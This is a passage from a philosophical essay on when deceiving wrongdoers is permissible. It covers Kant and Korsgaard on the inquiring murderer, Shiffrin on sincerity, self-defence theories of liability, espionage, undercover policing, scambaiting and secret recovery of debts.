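To join the two results, Korsgaard borrows a structure from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls separated ideal theory, which assumes that everyone acts justly and that conditions are favourable, from non-ideal theory, which covers cases where these assumptions don't hold. His strict conception of justice forbids trading equal liberty for economic gain. His more general one requires only that inequalities benefit everyone, especially the worst off. In a society so poor that legal liberties make no difference to people's lives, a temporary inequality may be just if it helps create conditions in which people can use those liberties. The strict conception then becomes a goal to work towards, while the general one always remains binding.

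Korsgaard treats the Formula of Humanity as the ideal and the Formula of Universal Law as the minimum. Ordinarily we should live up to the ideal, which rules out all lies. When doing so would make us tools of evil, we may depart from it, but we must stay within the minimum, and the ideal helps us choose the least objectionable departure. She compares this with Kant's view of war, in which a state may fight but must let the goal of peace guide how it fights.

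Korsgaard's theory doesn't simply let us break moral rules whenever the consequences are "very bad". She thinks such a rule would leave us to guess how bad they must be, and that someone would soon ask why slightly bad consequences aren't enough. Her theory also explains why a decent person might regret a lie that she was right to tell. But we must still judge when circumstances are evil enough to set the ideal aside, and an employer who is a month late with the wages is not as easy a case as the murderer at the door.

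She also argues more directly for the lie. A deceiver is trying to use your honesty as a tool, and you don't have to let him. You may resist his lies by lying, just as you may resist force with force. Kant made this argument in his lectures on ethics, where he called a lie "a weapon of defense" when silence will not save the speaker.

So far this shows only that you may lie to the murderer, but most people think you ought to. Korsgaard gives two reasons why a good person would lie. We have a duty to help others, and we owe it to ourselves not to let our honesty be used for evil. The law should not enforce either duty, so she agrees with Kant that nobody should punish a householder who tells the truth.

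### The philanthropist with a false survey

On Korsgaard's argument, you may lie to the murderer because he uses deception or force, not because his purpose is evil. She sees this as a virtue of the argument, since it does not permit us to lie to people just because we think their aims are bad. Live Action's actors could not have used it against clinic staff who had not deceived them. The worker could not use it against an employer who openly refuses to pay, and the clerk could not use it against a lender who deceived his borrowers years ago but is not deceiving the clerk now.

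But if purposes don't matter, we may also lie to deceivers whose purposes are good. Korsgaard discusses a philanthropist who pretends to conduct a survey to find people who meet his criteria for receiving money. You know what he is doing and don't meet the criteria, but you could get the money by lying. He thinks you believe the survey is real, so the lie would work even if everyone in your position told it.

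Korsgaard accepts that she can't show this lie to be wrong. She says only that the reasons for lying to the murderer don't apply here, since you have no duty to make yourself happier and nobody would tell such a lie out of self-respect. She thinks the best response is to tell the philanthropist that you know what he is up to.

That is too lenient. The lie diverts money from people the philanthropist meant to help, and his sneakiness hardly entitles the liar to it. Korsgaard's argument from resistance supports a lie that stops the murderer from using the liar, but not one that exploits the philanthropist's trick for profit. We could exclude the case by allowing lies to deceivers only when the lies protect someone. But whether anyone needs protecting depends largely on what the deceiver intends, so purposes would matter after all.

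### Does the lie really pass the test?

Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, argues that the universal law test also forbids the lie to the murderer. The householder's maxim, he says, is "lie to murderers", whereas Korsgaard needs it to be "lie to people you believe are murderers". If everyone lied to murderers, any murderer, knowing he is one, could infer that the householder would lie to him, whether or not he thought she had recognised him. If Pruss is right, the minimum and the ideal both forbid the lie, and the two-level theory loses its main example.

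Pruss has several arguments for leaving beliefs out of the maxim:

- A person who resolves to learn from the wise cares about wisdom. She doesn't want to learn from whoever happens to strike her as wise.
- If a philanthropist wants to fund good science and is about to give money to a quack, you help her by pointing out the mistake. Her maxim must therefore be to fund good science, and not merely what she takes for it.
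- Imagine a drug that cures one unpleasant disease but kills patients who have another, which doctors easily mistake for the first. A doctor who knows that her patient has the first disease may prescribe it. But if every doctor who merely thought she knew this did the same, the deaths would outweigh the cures. Putting the doctor's belief into the maxim makes a permissible prescription look wrong.

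One difficulty is that people cannot set out to lie to murderers they haven't recognised. Pruss answers that Kant's test imagines the maxim as a law of nature, so in the imagined world people say false things to murderers even when they don't recognise them.

Pruss's version of the test is too strict. A poker player's maxim might be to call when her opponent is bluffing, in order to win the pot. If it were a law of nature that players always called a bluff, nobody would bluff, and calling one would never win anything. Pruss's version would seem to forbid calling a bluff, which is absurd. His examples do show that we want our beliefs to be true, but the householder can act only on the beliefs she has, and the same would be true of everyone else if they adopted her practice. Korsgaard's reading of the test therefore seems better, and the lie passes on that reading.

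### The murderer who announces his purpose

Korsgaard's argument fails when the murderer is open about what he wants. If everyone lied to self-declared murderers, none of them would believe what they were told. In a note, she says your only recourse against such a man is to refuse to answer.

Richard Chappell objects to this in *Korsgaard's "Inquiring Murderer" problem* (2010), a post on his blog Philosophy, et cetera. In his example, a Nazi asks whether the man at your upstairs window is a Jew, and he is. If you refuse to answer, the Nazi will go in and find out, so Korsgaard's advice, he argues, is as useless as Kant's. Pruss makes the same point in *Lying, Deception and Kant* (2001) about the Gestapo, whose intentions everyone knew. One of Chappell's readers proposed a general policy of being as misleading as possible. Chappell replied that a Nazi who knew of the policy would ignore whatever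 you said and go upstairs.

However, Chappell leaves out the next sentence of Korsgaard's note, which says that you may lie if the murderer extorts an answer by force. An armed officer who will search the house unless you satisfy him is arguably doing that, so Korsgaard can allow the lie in many of the cases that trouble her critics. But she also says that the universal law test holds even in the worst circumstances, and this lie fails it. She has to give up either the test or the permission to lie. It would be better to give up the test and rely on her argument about resistance, which doesn't depend on the murderer hiding his purpose.

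Pruss describes two cases that support the same conclusion, although he uses them for a different purpose. A woman fleeing a murderer reaches a crossroads, drops her handkerchief and leaves footprints on the left-hand road, and then takes the right-hand one. Another victim hides in the bushes from a man with a shotgun and props up her hat on a stick a yard away. Both pursuers know that their victims know what they intend, so the tricks would fool nobody if everyone used them. The universal law test therefore forbids the tricks, and so does the Formula of Humanity. Yet hardly anyone thinks it wrong for a person running for her life to mislead her pursuer in this way.

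Pruss is willing to defend an absolute ban on lying. He regards a lie as a kind of treason, because the speaker invites the listener's trust and betrays it in the same act. Laying a false trail doesn't invite anyone's trust, so he thinks even someone who forbids every lie can allow it. This is a more promising basis for distinguishing lying from misleading than Aquinas's claim about the natural purpose of speech. But it is doubtful that a gunman who demands an answer has accepted an invitation to trust anyone.

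### Shiffrin on what the murderer wants to know

Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher and legal scholar, begins with the murderer's purpose, which Korsgaard left out. In her book *Speech Matters* (2014), she argues that lying is wrong even when it deceives nobody. We depend on sincere speech to know what other people think, and we need it most when we are in conflict with them, since otherwise we can settle disputes only by force. A liar acts on a principle that would give others no good reason to trust what anyone says.

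We don't presume that every statement is sincere, though. An actor on stage is not lying, and in Shiffrin's view neither is someone who makes a polite remark mainly to make a guest feel welcome. She calls these situations "justified suspended contexts" because there is good reason to suspend the usual presumption of truthfulness. In a passage that Scanlon (2017) quotes in *Thinkers, Lies, and Freedom of Speech*, she says a criminal's plan to use some information to commit a crime creates such a context, but only "with respect to that information".

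In *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, a reply to critics of her book, Shiffrin (2019) argues that you may speak falsely to a murderer who asks where your friend is because you could not ethically give him a true answer. If you freely told him, you would be complicit in the killing, so the usual presumption that you are answering truthfully can't apply. This argument does not depend on the murderer having forfeited anything. Nor is it enough that you don't owe him the information, since you don't owe strangers your private thoughts either, and that doesn't entitle you to lie about them.

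This covers the Nazi, whether or not he hides his purpose, and the fraudster, since your real card number would help him steal. But the permission is narrow. On Shiffrin's view, you may not lie to the murderer about the legal penalty for murder, even if the lie would deter him. Simpson explains in *Speech Matters*, a review of her book of the same name, that she also rules out elaborate performances. You may not invent a long story for the murderer or pretend to be on his side while secretly working against him. So apparently you could give the fraudster a false number, but you could not spend an hour pretending to be a confused pensioner to keep him from his next victim.

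Even the narrow permission to lie to a deceiver does not cover a lie told with a solemn assurance that it is true. Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, notes that Shiffrin thinks it wrong to promise the murderer that you are telling the truth and then lie about where your friend is. Similarly, according to Korsgaard, the false answers Kant allowed in his lectures could not come with a specific assurance that they were true.

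It is hard to see why the assurance should matter so much. A murderer who knew the rule would only have to ask "Do you promise?", and an honest householder would be left, as on Augustine's view, with only a refusal that gives her friend away. Shiffrin's own reasoning also counts against giving the assurance this weight. If you can't ethically tell the murderer where your friend is, you can't ethically keep a promise to tell him, so his purpose should cancel the presumption that the promise is sincere, just as it does for the answer.

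### Lying back to liars

Several of Shiffrin's critics asked why a liar should still be owed honesty when he has broken the rules he expects others to keep. Shiffrin answers that breaking a duty does not entitle everyone else to break it in return. If someone fails to buy compulsory health insurance, it may be right to fine him, but it would be wrong to refuse him treatment. A response to wrongdoing should condemn it and encourage the person to do better. Lying to the liar is wrong in itself, weakens the trust that third parties rely on, and denies him an honest relationship that might help him reform.

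She also doubts that anyone can forfeit the right to the truth about matters relevant to their own moral recovery. In her view, people deserve respect because of their capacity to act morally, which they keep even when they use it badly.

This argument is persuasive against lying to people as payback. A business that cheats a dishonest supplier because "he started it" teaches him nothing and may well harm its own customers. The argument is much less persuasive against Korsgaard, who sees the lie as a way to stop the deceiver. Shiffrin says that if someone batters you, you should call the police and not hit back unless you must to protect your body. That exception is very close to Korsgaard's point. If a victim may hit back when nothing else will protect her, Shiffrin needs a further reason why she may not lie in the same circumstances.

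### The hostage negotiator

Shiffrin holds that a police negotiator does wrong if he lies to a hostage-taker about whether the police have met or will meet his demands, even to get the hostages released. The true answer would not help the hostage-taker commit his crime, so the murderer's exception doesn't apply. People also need to be able to rely on such statements to end a violent conflict by talking.

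Simpson thinks this treats trust as more fragile than it is. Shiffrin believes a community can repair its relations with violent criminals. If so, it can surely repair them with people who have told lies, and with those they lied to. Her arguments give a reason not to deceive a hostage-taker, but an emergency can outweigh it. Greene (2019), in *Is Sincerity the First Virtue of Social Institutions?*, also questions whether insincerity necessarily undermines the police's work of gathering knowledge. Shiffrin replies that when citizens can't trust the police, the police have to rely mainly on force.

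Shiffrin has some support from practitioners. Mahon reports that some hostage negotiators argue against lying because they need the hostage-taker's trust to get people out alive. That is a good reason for negotiators to be honest nearly all the time, since the next hostage-taker may have heard how the last negotiation ended. But it is a claim about what works, and Shiffrin says her argument doesn't depend on such claims. The negotiators' argument also wouldn't cover a case in which the negotiator had good grounds to think a lie would free the hostages and the truth would get them killed.

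Mahon, who holds that deception is worse than coercion, cites an example from the philosopher Joseph Betz. Police surround a house where a murderer is hiding. Betz thinks they may storm it and kill him if he fights back, but that it would be wrong to get him to surrender by falsely telling him they won't prosecute him for murder. Mahon finds this convincing and suggests that Shiffrin might agree.

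Concern for the murderer's moral recovery is a strange reason to rule out lying to him when the only alternative is to shoot him. If the police lie, they can later tell him the truth and explain why they lied, and he may in time come to trust someone again, whereas if they shoot him dead, he has no chance to reform. Shiffrin's reasons for keeping communication open are also reasons for keeping him alive, so in such a case they seem to favour lying.

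## Is deceiving a wrongdoer a kind of self-defence?

Most people who approve of lying to the murderer have a simpler reason than any in Kant or Shiffrin. They think you may fight him off, and a lie is gentler than a fight. On this view deception is a means of defence, and you may lie to a person who is liable to be deceived if the lie is necessary and proportionate. Korsgaard allowed people to resist lies with lies, but this view requires only a threat, so it also permits lying to a murderer who is open about his plans.

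One advantage of treating deception as self-defence is that philosophers have worked on the rules of self-defence for decades. However, they had physical violence in mind, and not all of the rules apply to lies.

### Who is liable to a lie?

Every theory of liability covers the murderer. The theories differ over people who threaten someone without being wicked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which revised its entry on self-defence in September 2026, discusses several such cases of killing, and it is easy to adapt them to lying:

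- A homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from prison. His innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings her bell, and she aims a shotgun at him. He could save himself by shouting that the police are behind her.
- A careful driver loses control of her well-kept van on a hill, with a pedestrian below. Over the radio, you could tell her falsely that a side road is clear, so that she turns into it and hits a wall.
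- A man delirious with fever is looking for your friend with a knife. You could tell him that your friend has left.

Kimberly Ferzan defends the culpability account, on which people are liable only if they are to blame for an unjust threat. None of these three is to blame, so on this account none is liable to the lie.

Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka think that responsibility is enough to make someone liable, even without blame. For Otsuka, being responsible means being of sound mind, in control of what one does and aware that it is dangerous. The homeowner meets these conditions because she chose to aim a gun at a man and was wrong about him. McMahan thinks the driver is liable too, because she chose to drive knowing that driving can kill, so it is fairer for her to suffer from her bad luck than for the pedestrian to. The delirious man is not responsible, so he isn't liable.

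Jonathan Quong agrees that responsibility is necessary, but adds that a liable person must have treated someone as if he lacked a right he has. The homeowner does this, since she acts as though she may shoot the twin. The driver does not, because careful driving benefits everyone and nobody has a right that others give it up. David Clark objects that this is too narrow, because someone who wrongly believes that nobody is in danger makes no mistake about rights but may still be liable.

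Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account is the broadest. She thinks people are liable if they will violate the victim's right not to be killed unless stopped, whether or not they can help it, so all three people are liable. Critics object that a falling stone would violate rights on this account, though Thomson could reply that only moral agents have duties to violate.

These disagreements determine who may live when the defence is lethal, but they matter much less for most lies. Lying to the delirious man barely harms him and saves a life, so it is justified as the lesser evil even if he keeps all his rights. The usual objection to the culpability account is that it leaves people defenceless against innocent threats, but this objection is weaker when a nearly harmless lie would save them.

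The theories matter again when the deception itself does serious harm, as it does to the driver who hits the wall. They also affect what you owe people afterwards. If the delirious man was never liable, you owe him an explanation when he recovers, but the murderer has no claim to one.

### If you may shoot him, may you lie to him?

Someone who has lost the right not to be hit may still have the right not to be deceived. Many people assume that losing the first right means losing the second. Mahon attributes this assumption to Sissela Bok, who thought that if we may use force against a murderer, lying to him must be at least as permissible. Henry Sidgwick had already found it strange that we may kill in self-defence but not lie.

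Mahon rejects the inference, even when the deception would do no more harm than the force. His argument goes like this:

1. Deception is not a kind of force. Force overpowers people or makes refusal costly, while a lie changes what they believe. Permission to use force therefore doesn't automatically include permission to lie.
2. As Korsgaard argued, to deceive people is to treat them merely as a means, because they can't agree to it.
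3. Deception does this more completely than force. A bank teller with a gun to her head knows what the robber is doing and may find a way to resist. A woman who gives a con artist money for a church roof thinks she is doing good, so it doesn't occur to her to resist.
4. Force need not treat anyone merely as a means. All of us can agree that if we threaten innocent lives and nothing else will stop us, others may use force on us, and even kill us.
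5. We can't make a similar agreement about deception, because it would remove the trust that deception depends on.
6. Deception is therefore always wrong, while force is sometimes permissible, and a permission to use force never brings with it a permission to deceive.

The fifth step is the weakest. In the fourth, Mahon asks what all of us could accept in advance, not whether the murderer agrees at the moment the police shoot him. Deception meets that standard too, because anybody can sensibly say, "If I ever come looking for my wife with a knife, tell me she has gone." The lie could still work because, as Korsgaard pointed out, a murderer usually assumes that nobody has recognised him. An agreement that covers only people who threaten lives also wouldn't give anyone reason to distrust ordinary conversation.

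The third step has more in its favour. Mahon quotes a note in which Korsgaard suggests that lies may violate autonomy more deeply than force does, because a liar uses the victim's reason instead of just ignoring it. But Mahon is comparing lies and force that do equal harm, and in practice the harms are rarely equal. Even if a lie is worse than an equally harmful blow, a lie that sends the murderer away unhurt can still be much better than shooting him.

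Mahon seems right that permission to use force against someone doesn't entail permission to deceive him. A soldier may shoot at an enemy but may not wave a white flag to lure him into the open, because soldiers on both sides need to be able to surrender later. A wrongdoer may also be liable to some kinds of treatment but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which an attacker is liable to more harm when the harm stops him than when it uses him as a means. A lie that sends the murderer down the street only removes the danger he poses, whereas an undercover officer who gets a drug dealer to lead him to the rest of the gang is using the dealer. Anyone who defends such an operation has to show that the dealer has lost his right not to be deceived in this way.

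### Fabre on spies

Cécile Fabre has tried to show this for espionage in her book *Spying through a Glass Darkly* and in a later reply to critics. *Espionage, Ethics, and Law* (Fabre 2024) describes an agent of Green, a state in conflict with Blue, an organisation that seizes territory partly through terrorism. The agent befriends Blue's fighters, hides his allegiance and reports on a possible attack, so that Green can eliminate the fighters before they strike.

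Fabre argues that the fighters have forfeited their right not to be deceived, because they threaten other people's fundamental rights. By these she means rights to the freedoms and resources people need to lead a flourishing life. She thinks deceiving someone to stop the threat he poses does not wrong him, even if deception usually treats people merely as a means. The deception must still be necessary, proportionate and effective. It must also serve a just end, so Blue's spies can't use her argument to support their own attack.

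Parry, in a review of *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, explains that on Fabre's theory people can also lack the usual right because they have an enforceable duty to help someone in need. Suppose an honest neighbour would tell the murderer where your friend is. If she has a duty to put up with a small deception to save a life, you don't wrong her by lying to her. This is plausible for a single lie, but much less so for years of pretended friendship.

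### The people around the target

A spy can rarely deceive only the guilty. In another of Fabre's cases, Green's agent joins the household of a Blue commander who is preparing an attack, and must also deceive the commander's innocent relatives. In her book, Fabre justified deceiving the relatives by the doctrine of double effect, according to which it can be permissible to cause a harm you foresee but don't intend, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally.

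The philosopher Lars Christie objected that the agent does intend to deceive the relatives. If they found out who he was, they might tell the commander, so he needs them to believe his story. Fabre concedes that her original account was partly mistaken and that the agent may deceive them intentionally.

Christie offers two reasons why the agent may lie to the relatives. The lie protects him from people who might expose him. It also protects the relatives, because he might be justified in hurting or killing one who was about to give him away. Christie calls this second reason paternalistic, but Fabre disagrees, because paternalism means serving someone's interests without her consent, and the relatives would have reason to consent. She still accepts that the agent may lie out of concern for them. She adds that the commander might punish relatives who had suspected the agent, and that the lie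 spares them a terrible choice between exposing him and putting their own children at risk.

Neither reason is entirely convincing. Almost anyone who knows a spy might expose him, so the first reason would let him deceive nearly everybody he meets. The relatives haven't threatened anyone yet, and on most theories of liability people don't lose rights because of what they might do later. The second reason is weakened by the fact that the agent created most of the danger himself. It seems better to say that the relatives keep their right to the truth but the lives at stake override it. On this view, the agent should deceive them no more than the mission requires, and Green owes them something afterwards.

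Deception can also lead to the deaths of people who aren't its targets. According to Fabre, the British let the German navy sink Allied ships in the Second World War, with thousands of deaths, to avoid revealing that they had broken the Enigma code. They also fed the Germans false reports about where their rockets were landing. The Germans shortened the range, which spared central London and killed people in south London.

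Fabre thinks the rocket deception was harder to justify, because it contributed to deaths while the silence about Enigma only allowed them. Christie thinks the silence was harder to justify. He argues that the sailors were part of the plan, like a patient whose doctor withholds his medicine to study the disease. Fabre answers that the plan didn't depend on the sailors dying. If an illness had killed the crews just before the attack, the Germans would still have believed that their code was safe. This is a good reply about the deaths, although the plan did depend on the ships looking unprepared. In either case the dead had forfeited no rights, so only saving far more lives could justify what the British did.

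### Undercover police

Christopher Nathan takes a similar view of the police in *The Ethics of Undercover Policing*. Haeg's *Review of "The Ethics of Undercover Policing"* illustrates it with Paul, an officer who spends months working his way up to be a trusted adviser to Derek, the head of a ruthless criminal organisation. To speed this up, Paul manipulates Derek's mother, who thinks her son runs an honest business.

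Nathan argues that Derek has made himself liable to deception and manipulation by committing crimes, so he has no complaint when Paul, an undercover officer, deceives him. Derek's mother does have a complaint. Paul may deceive her only as a lesser evil, he may do much less to her than to Derek, and she may be entitled to some form of reparation. This matches what most people think about the two. Nathan rejects two other views. On a purely instrumental view, Paul's work is justified if it does more good than harm, whether the harm falls on Derek or on his mother. On a "dirty hands" view, whatever an undercover officer does is morally problematic, so Paul wrongs Derek even when he should go ahead.

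Haeg raises two difficulties for the analogy with self-defence. One is that some criminals don't clearly threaten anybody. Suppose Dom runs a scheme that will help people evade more than $1,000,000 in tax next year. Spread over a whole country, the loss may leave no one noticeably worse off, but it still seems permissible for the police to deceive Dom to stop him. Haeg suggests that taking part in a generally harmful kind of crime can be enough for liability, which isn't how self-defence normally works.

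The other difficulty is that the police want to do more than prevent harm. Suppose Paul finds a computer logged in to all of the gang's bank accounts and could ruin the gang for good by emptying them. If prevention were the only aim, necessity would require him to do so and end the operation. But the police would regard this as a partial failure, because they want to bring Derek to court. Haeg therefore suggests that undercover work is justified mainly because criminals deserve punishment. This would also explain why an officer may do less to Derek than someone Derek was attacking could do in self-defence, since punishing a murderer is less important than preventing a murder.

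The account based on desert probably describes police work better, but Paul deceives Derek before any court has found Derek guilty. That is harder to justify on this account, because punishment can wait for proof, whereas preventing harm often can't. If the police deceive suspects because of what they deserve, they need strong evidence before they begin, and getting that evidence is usually the point of the operation. Nathan does leave room for this aim, since he allows that criminals may owe it to their victims and to society to face punishment.

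### Making the crime in order to punish it

The liability view also requires the target to have been a wrongdoer before the police approached him. In entrapment, officers persuade someone to commit a crime he would not otherwise have committed, so that they can arrest and punish him. Haeg's *Entrapment and Manipulation* gives the example of an undercover officer who poses as a drug dealer at a university party and asks a student to deliver a package to a house down the street. The student refuses, but the officer keeps asking until he gives in. Other officers arrest him at the house.

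Tanyi, Hill and McLeod (2024), in *Policing, Undercover Policing and 'Dirty Hands'*, use entrapment to assess Nathan's objection that the dirty hands view makes wrongful acts central to undercover policing. Entrapment is an awkward example for Nathan because the officer does seem to wrong the target.

Haeg adapts a case from the Prohibition era, in which an officer swaps war stories with a fellow veteran to get the man to buy him whisky, and then arrests him. Everything the officer says could be true, since he could be a veteran who really wants a drink. Haeg thinks he wrongs the man by hiding his intention to put him in prison. Punishing the man would complete the manipulation, so Haeg thinks it normally wrongs him too, even though he is as guilty as if a real friend had asked for the whisky.

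Ferzan argues that if you insult a man's mother so that he will attack you and give you an excuse to hit him, you may not hit him in self-defence when he does. Similarly, an officer who talks a student into a crime can't justify deceiving the student by pointing to that crime.

Haeg would let the police offer someone the chance to commit a crime only when he would probably have committed one at least as serious anyway, and they could not easily have caught him. This would rule out the approach to the student. But Haeg also thinks the police could leave a wallet sticking out of an officer's pocket in an area full of pickpockets, which makes his rule look too loose. The number of thefts in a street is weak evidence about the particular person who takes the wallet, who may never have stolen anything before.

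### The case of Mark Kennedy

In practice, the police may target people who aren't liable at all. *Wilson v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis & Anor* (2021), a judgment of Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, concerns Mark Kennedy, an officer sent to infiltrate a social centre used by political activists in Nottingham. Kate Wilson, an environmental campaigner, moved to the city in October 2003 and soon met him as "Mark Stone". They had a sexual relationship until February 2005 and remained close until his real identity came out in October 2010.

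The police admitted that Kennedy had subjected her to inhuman and degrading treatment and had grossly violated her private life, but argued that his deployment had been necessary to prevent crime and disorder. The tribunal accepted that Kennedy had supplied significant intelligence, but found that the operation was neither necessary nor proportionate, even leaving aside the sexual relationship.

Wilson had no criminal convictions, and the police produced no evidence that serious crime was common among the people they were watching. When they first named her as a subject of surveillance, in May 2005, they wrongly placed her at a centre in Leeds. The main risks they listed were disruption, cost, inconvenience to the public and "severe embarrassment" to the government. A renewal form from 2006 records that Wilson was well connected and that her trust in Kennedy had allowed him to reach leading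 activists. The tribunal concluded that the real reason the police named her was that she was useful to him.

None of the four theories would make Wilson liable to this, because she wasn't threatening anyone. The police used her to get to other people, many of whom may not have been liable either. That left only a lesser-evil justification, and the police could not point to a danger anywhere near grave enough. They also went beyond their own limits. Kennedy's instructions did not allow sexual relationships, but his supervising officer knew that he and Wilson were close and failed to ask whether they were sleeping together. The problem went well beyond Kennedy. A public inquiry into undercover policing had given 27 women formal status on the basis that male officers had deceived them into sexual relationships.

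Fabre would rule out such relationships even with a dangerous target. According to Parry, she holds that a person who is deceived about a partner's identity has not validly consented, and that sex without valid consent is never permissible. Parry doubts that the ban should be absolute. During the Japanese occupation of China, Zheng Pingru formed a sexual relationship with a senior officer of the brutal collaborationist secret police to gather information and enable his assassination. Parry finds it hard to believe that she acted wrongly, but he dislikes every explanation of why her conduct wasn't wrong, including the idea that a man could forfeit his right against sex without consent. Unlike Wilson's case, Pingru's is hard, because her target was helping to terrorise a population.

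### How far may you go with a telephone fraudster?

The fraudster who claims to work for your bank is a much easier target to identify. He is to blame for what he is doing, he chose to do it, he ignores your rights and he will cause the loss, so he is liable to something under all four theories. Even a prank caller who made the same claim could hardly complain if you read him a false card number. Some people go much further and lead fraudsters on as a hobby, which they call scambaiting.

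The mildest form of defensive deception is wasting a phone scammer's time. An hour on the phone with you does him very little harm, so the deception is proportionate, but it is necessary only if you have no better way to keep him from his next victim. If you could report his number in two minutes and get it cut off, you would protect more people that way.

Suppose you lie to a phone scammer to waste an hour of his time, but this protects nobody because a colleague is ringing the next person on the list. It is unclear whether you wrong him. Some philosophers think that attackers are liable only to necessary harm, so he would have a small complaint. Others think that unnecessary harm to a liable person is wrong but doesn't wrong him. Quong takes a middle position, that even a culpable attacker keeps a right against serious harm that others could easily avoid doing to him. A wasted hour is not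 serious harm, so it wouldn't violate that right. Some philosophers also defend hopeless resistance to an attack as a protest against the wrong, which might excuse deceiving the scammer even when it protects nobody.

Getting information out of him is easier to justify, even though it means using him. If you learn which account he wants the money sent to, the bank may be able to block it, which could also protect people his colleagues are targeting. He is plausibly liable to being used this way because he knowingly takes part in their scheme. But the information has to go to someone who can act on it. Publishing the name on the account is reckless, since the account may belong to another of the gang's victims.

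Deceiving a fraudster to humiliate him is different from deceiving him to protect people. Some scambaiters might promise a fraudster money to pose for a degrading photograph, then post it online. He is still liable to deception that protects people, but the photograph protects hardly anyone. It might put him off fraud, though blocking his account would do more, and people could still be finding the picture for the rest of his life. The photograph serves as punishment or entertainment, and the scambaiter has no more authority than any other stranger to humiliate him for either purpose.

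It is worse still if a gang is holding the caller captive and beats him when he misses his targets. On the culpability account, he may not be liable at all. McMahan thinks people with a partial excuse such as duress are liable to less harm, while Quong thinks the limit depends on the importance of the right they threaten, whatever their excuse. On either view, you may give the captive a false number, because it does him so little harm and protects your savings. But you can't tell a captive from a willing crook over the telephone, which is a good reason to avoid anything that would be cruel to a captive.

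Breaking into the fraudster's computer can do the most good and the most damage. An intruder might find a list of people who are about to send money and warn them in time. Fabre accepts computer hacking as a means of protecting fundamental rights, so there is no reason to rule it out in principle, and the fraudster has little claim to keep such a list private. But the gang may have hijacked the computer from someone else, and it may hold private details of hundreds of victims. Any harm to the owner or the victims has to meet the much stricter standard for harming bystanders. An amateur could also destroy evidence that the police need.

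The break-in is therefore permissible only in rare cases, where people are about to lose a great deal, the police or the bank won't act in time, and the intruder knows enough to avoid harming anyone else. Even then, the intruder may copy the list and warn the people on it, but may not read the fraudster's family letters or watch him through his camera.

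## May people secretly take back what a wrongdoer owes them?

Lying to a fraudster may protect his next victim, but it doesn't get the last victim's money back. Recovering what a wrongdoer took or refuses to pay needs a separate argument. Theologians and jurists have worked on one for centuries, mostly for cases where someone takes the thing secretly because asking has failed.

### Your own bicycle and somebody else's money

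The woman who wheels her own bicycle out of the thief's yard is not stealing, but by Aquinas's reasoning she still does wrong. *Whether theft is always a sin?* says that a person who stealthily takes back her own property from someone holding it unjustly owes the holder no compensation, but sins against "general justice" by making herself the judge of her own claim. As in Kant's essay, the act may be wrong even though the wrongdoer has no grounds for complaint.

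English common law was more lenient. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* that an owner may retake wrongfully taken goods wherever he finds them, since they might disappear before a court could act. If his horse turns up at a fair or a public inn, he may lead it away. He may not break open a private stable or cross a third person's land to get it, unless the taking was a felony, and he may not retake it if that would mean a fight. These limits address much of Aquinas's worry, because they keep the peace and a court can still decide the matter if the other man claims the horse.

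A debt is a harder case, because a worker who helps herself to the 600 her employer owes her is taking his property to satisfy her claim. If she takes a laptop instead, she also decides what it is worth and that he can do without it. The common-law right to retake goods covers neither act, since it applies only to things that already belong to the person taking them.

John Locke gives a reason to think equivalent value might be enough. In sections 10 and 11 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argues that in a state of nature, where there is no government, a crime creates two rights. Everyone has a right to punish the offender, to restrain him and deter others. Only the injured person has a right to reparation, though others may help her get it. She may take the offender's "goods or service" to make up her loss. Once there is a government, a magistrate may pardon the crime but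 can't cancel the reparation, because only the injured person can give it up.

This explains why the worker may have a claim on her employer's goods when a passer-by has none, but it does not show that she may collect the debt herself today. Locke thought people leave the state of nature largely because they are bad judges of their own cases. He held that if a thief has already taken everything you have, you may pursue him only by appealing to the law. He made an exception where courts exist but openly pervert justice. So the worker needs to show that the law has failed her, and Catholic moralists tried to say when it has.

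### What the Catholic moralists required

Catholic doctrine treats secret recovery, or occult compensation, as a form of self-defence. The 1908 *Catholic Encyclopedia* article, republished by New Advent, argues that it resembles theft but is not theft, because its purpose and effect are to stop a wrong. O'Hare's *Compensation, Occult*, an entry in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, adds that without secret recovery the moral law would protect the oppressor. The self-defence account fits withheld wages well, since that wrong is ongoing. Both entries allow the practice only under strict conditions.

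O'Hare says the debt must be certain, not merely probable, and owed in strict justice rather than out of gratitude, fairness or charity. A worker can't secretly take a bonus she feels her loyalty deserved. The workers in *Can Employees Take Company Property as Compensation for Harm?*, from the Islamic advice website SeekersGuidance, also fail this condition. They have been selling their company's used recyclable material and calling the proceeds compensation for risks to their health. The website answers that they may not do this. They might have had a good claim for damages, but nobody had established whether the company owed them anything, or how much.

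The creditor must also have no workable legal remedy, meaning that the courts would fail her or would involve losses "out of all proportion with the gain", in the wording of the New Advent article. She may therefore have to sue even if a claim would be slow, unpleasant and fairly expensive.

The wronged person may take no more than she is owed, and it must be broadly the same kind of thing. O'Hare holds that money can replace money or goods, but that someone whose employer has slandered her may not take damages from the employer's petty cash. A reputation has no agreed price, so she would be deciding for herself how much she was owed.

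The taking is permissible only if it harms nobody else and the debtor loses only the property taken. A secret taking can easily break this condition, because people look for a thief when money goes missing. If a worker secretly takes the wages she is owed and the manager blames the cashier, the cashier suffers for it.

Finally, she must be ready to give the money back. If the debtor or his heirs pay later, she has collected twice and must return one of the payments.

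A person can break some of these rules without becoming a thief. The New Advent article follows Aquinas in holding that a creditor who skipped the courts did wrong but has nothing to return if the debt was real. That seems right with respect to the debtor, because he lost only what he owed. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who was mistaken about the debt or took too much.

Even the doctrine's defenders advised almost everyone against using it. O'Hare thinks people should rarely do it and advisers should recommend it even more rarely, because bypassing the courts is somewhat disorderly even when they are useless, people judge badly when their own interests are involved, and the person may end up on trial for theft. The 1908 article adds that few people are fit to decide their own case without a "prudent and disinterested counsellor". This advice was consistent with defending the doctrine,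 since they thought whether the act was just depended on the facts, which the person taking the money was badly placed to judge.

### Servants who raised their own wages

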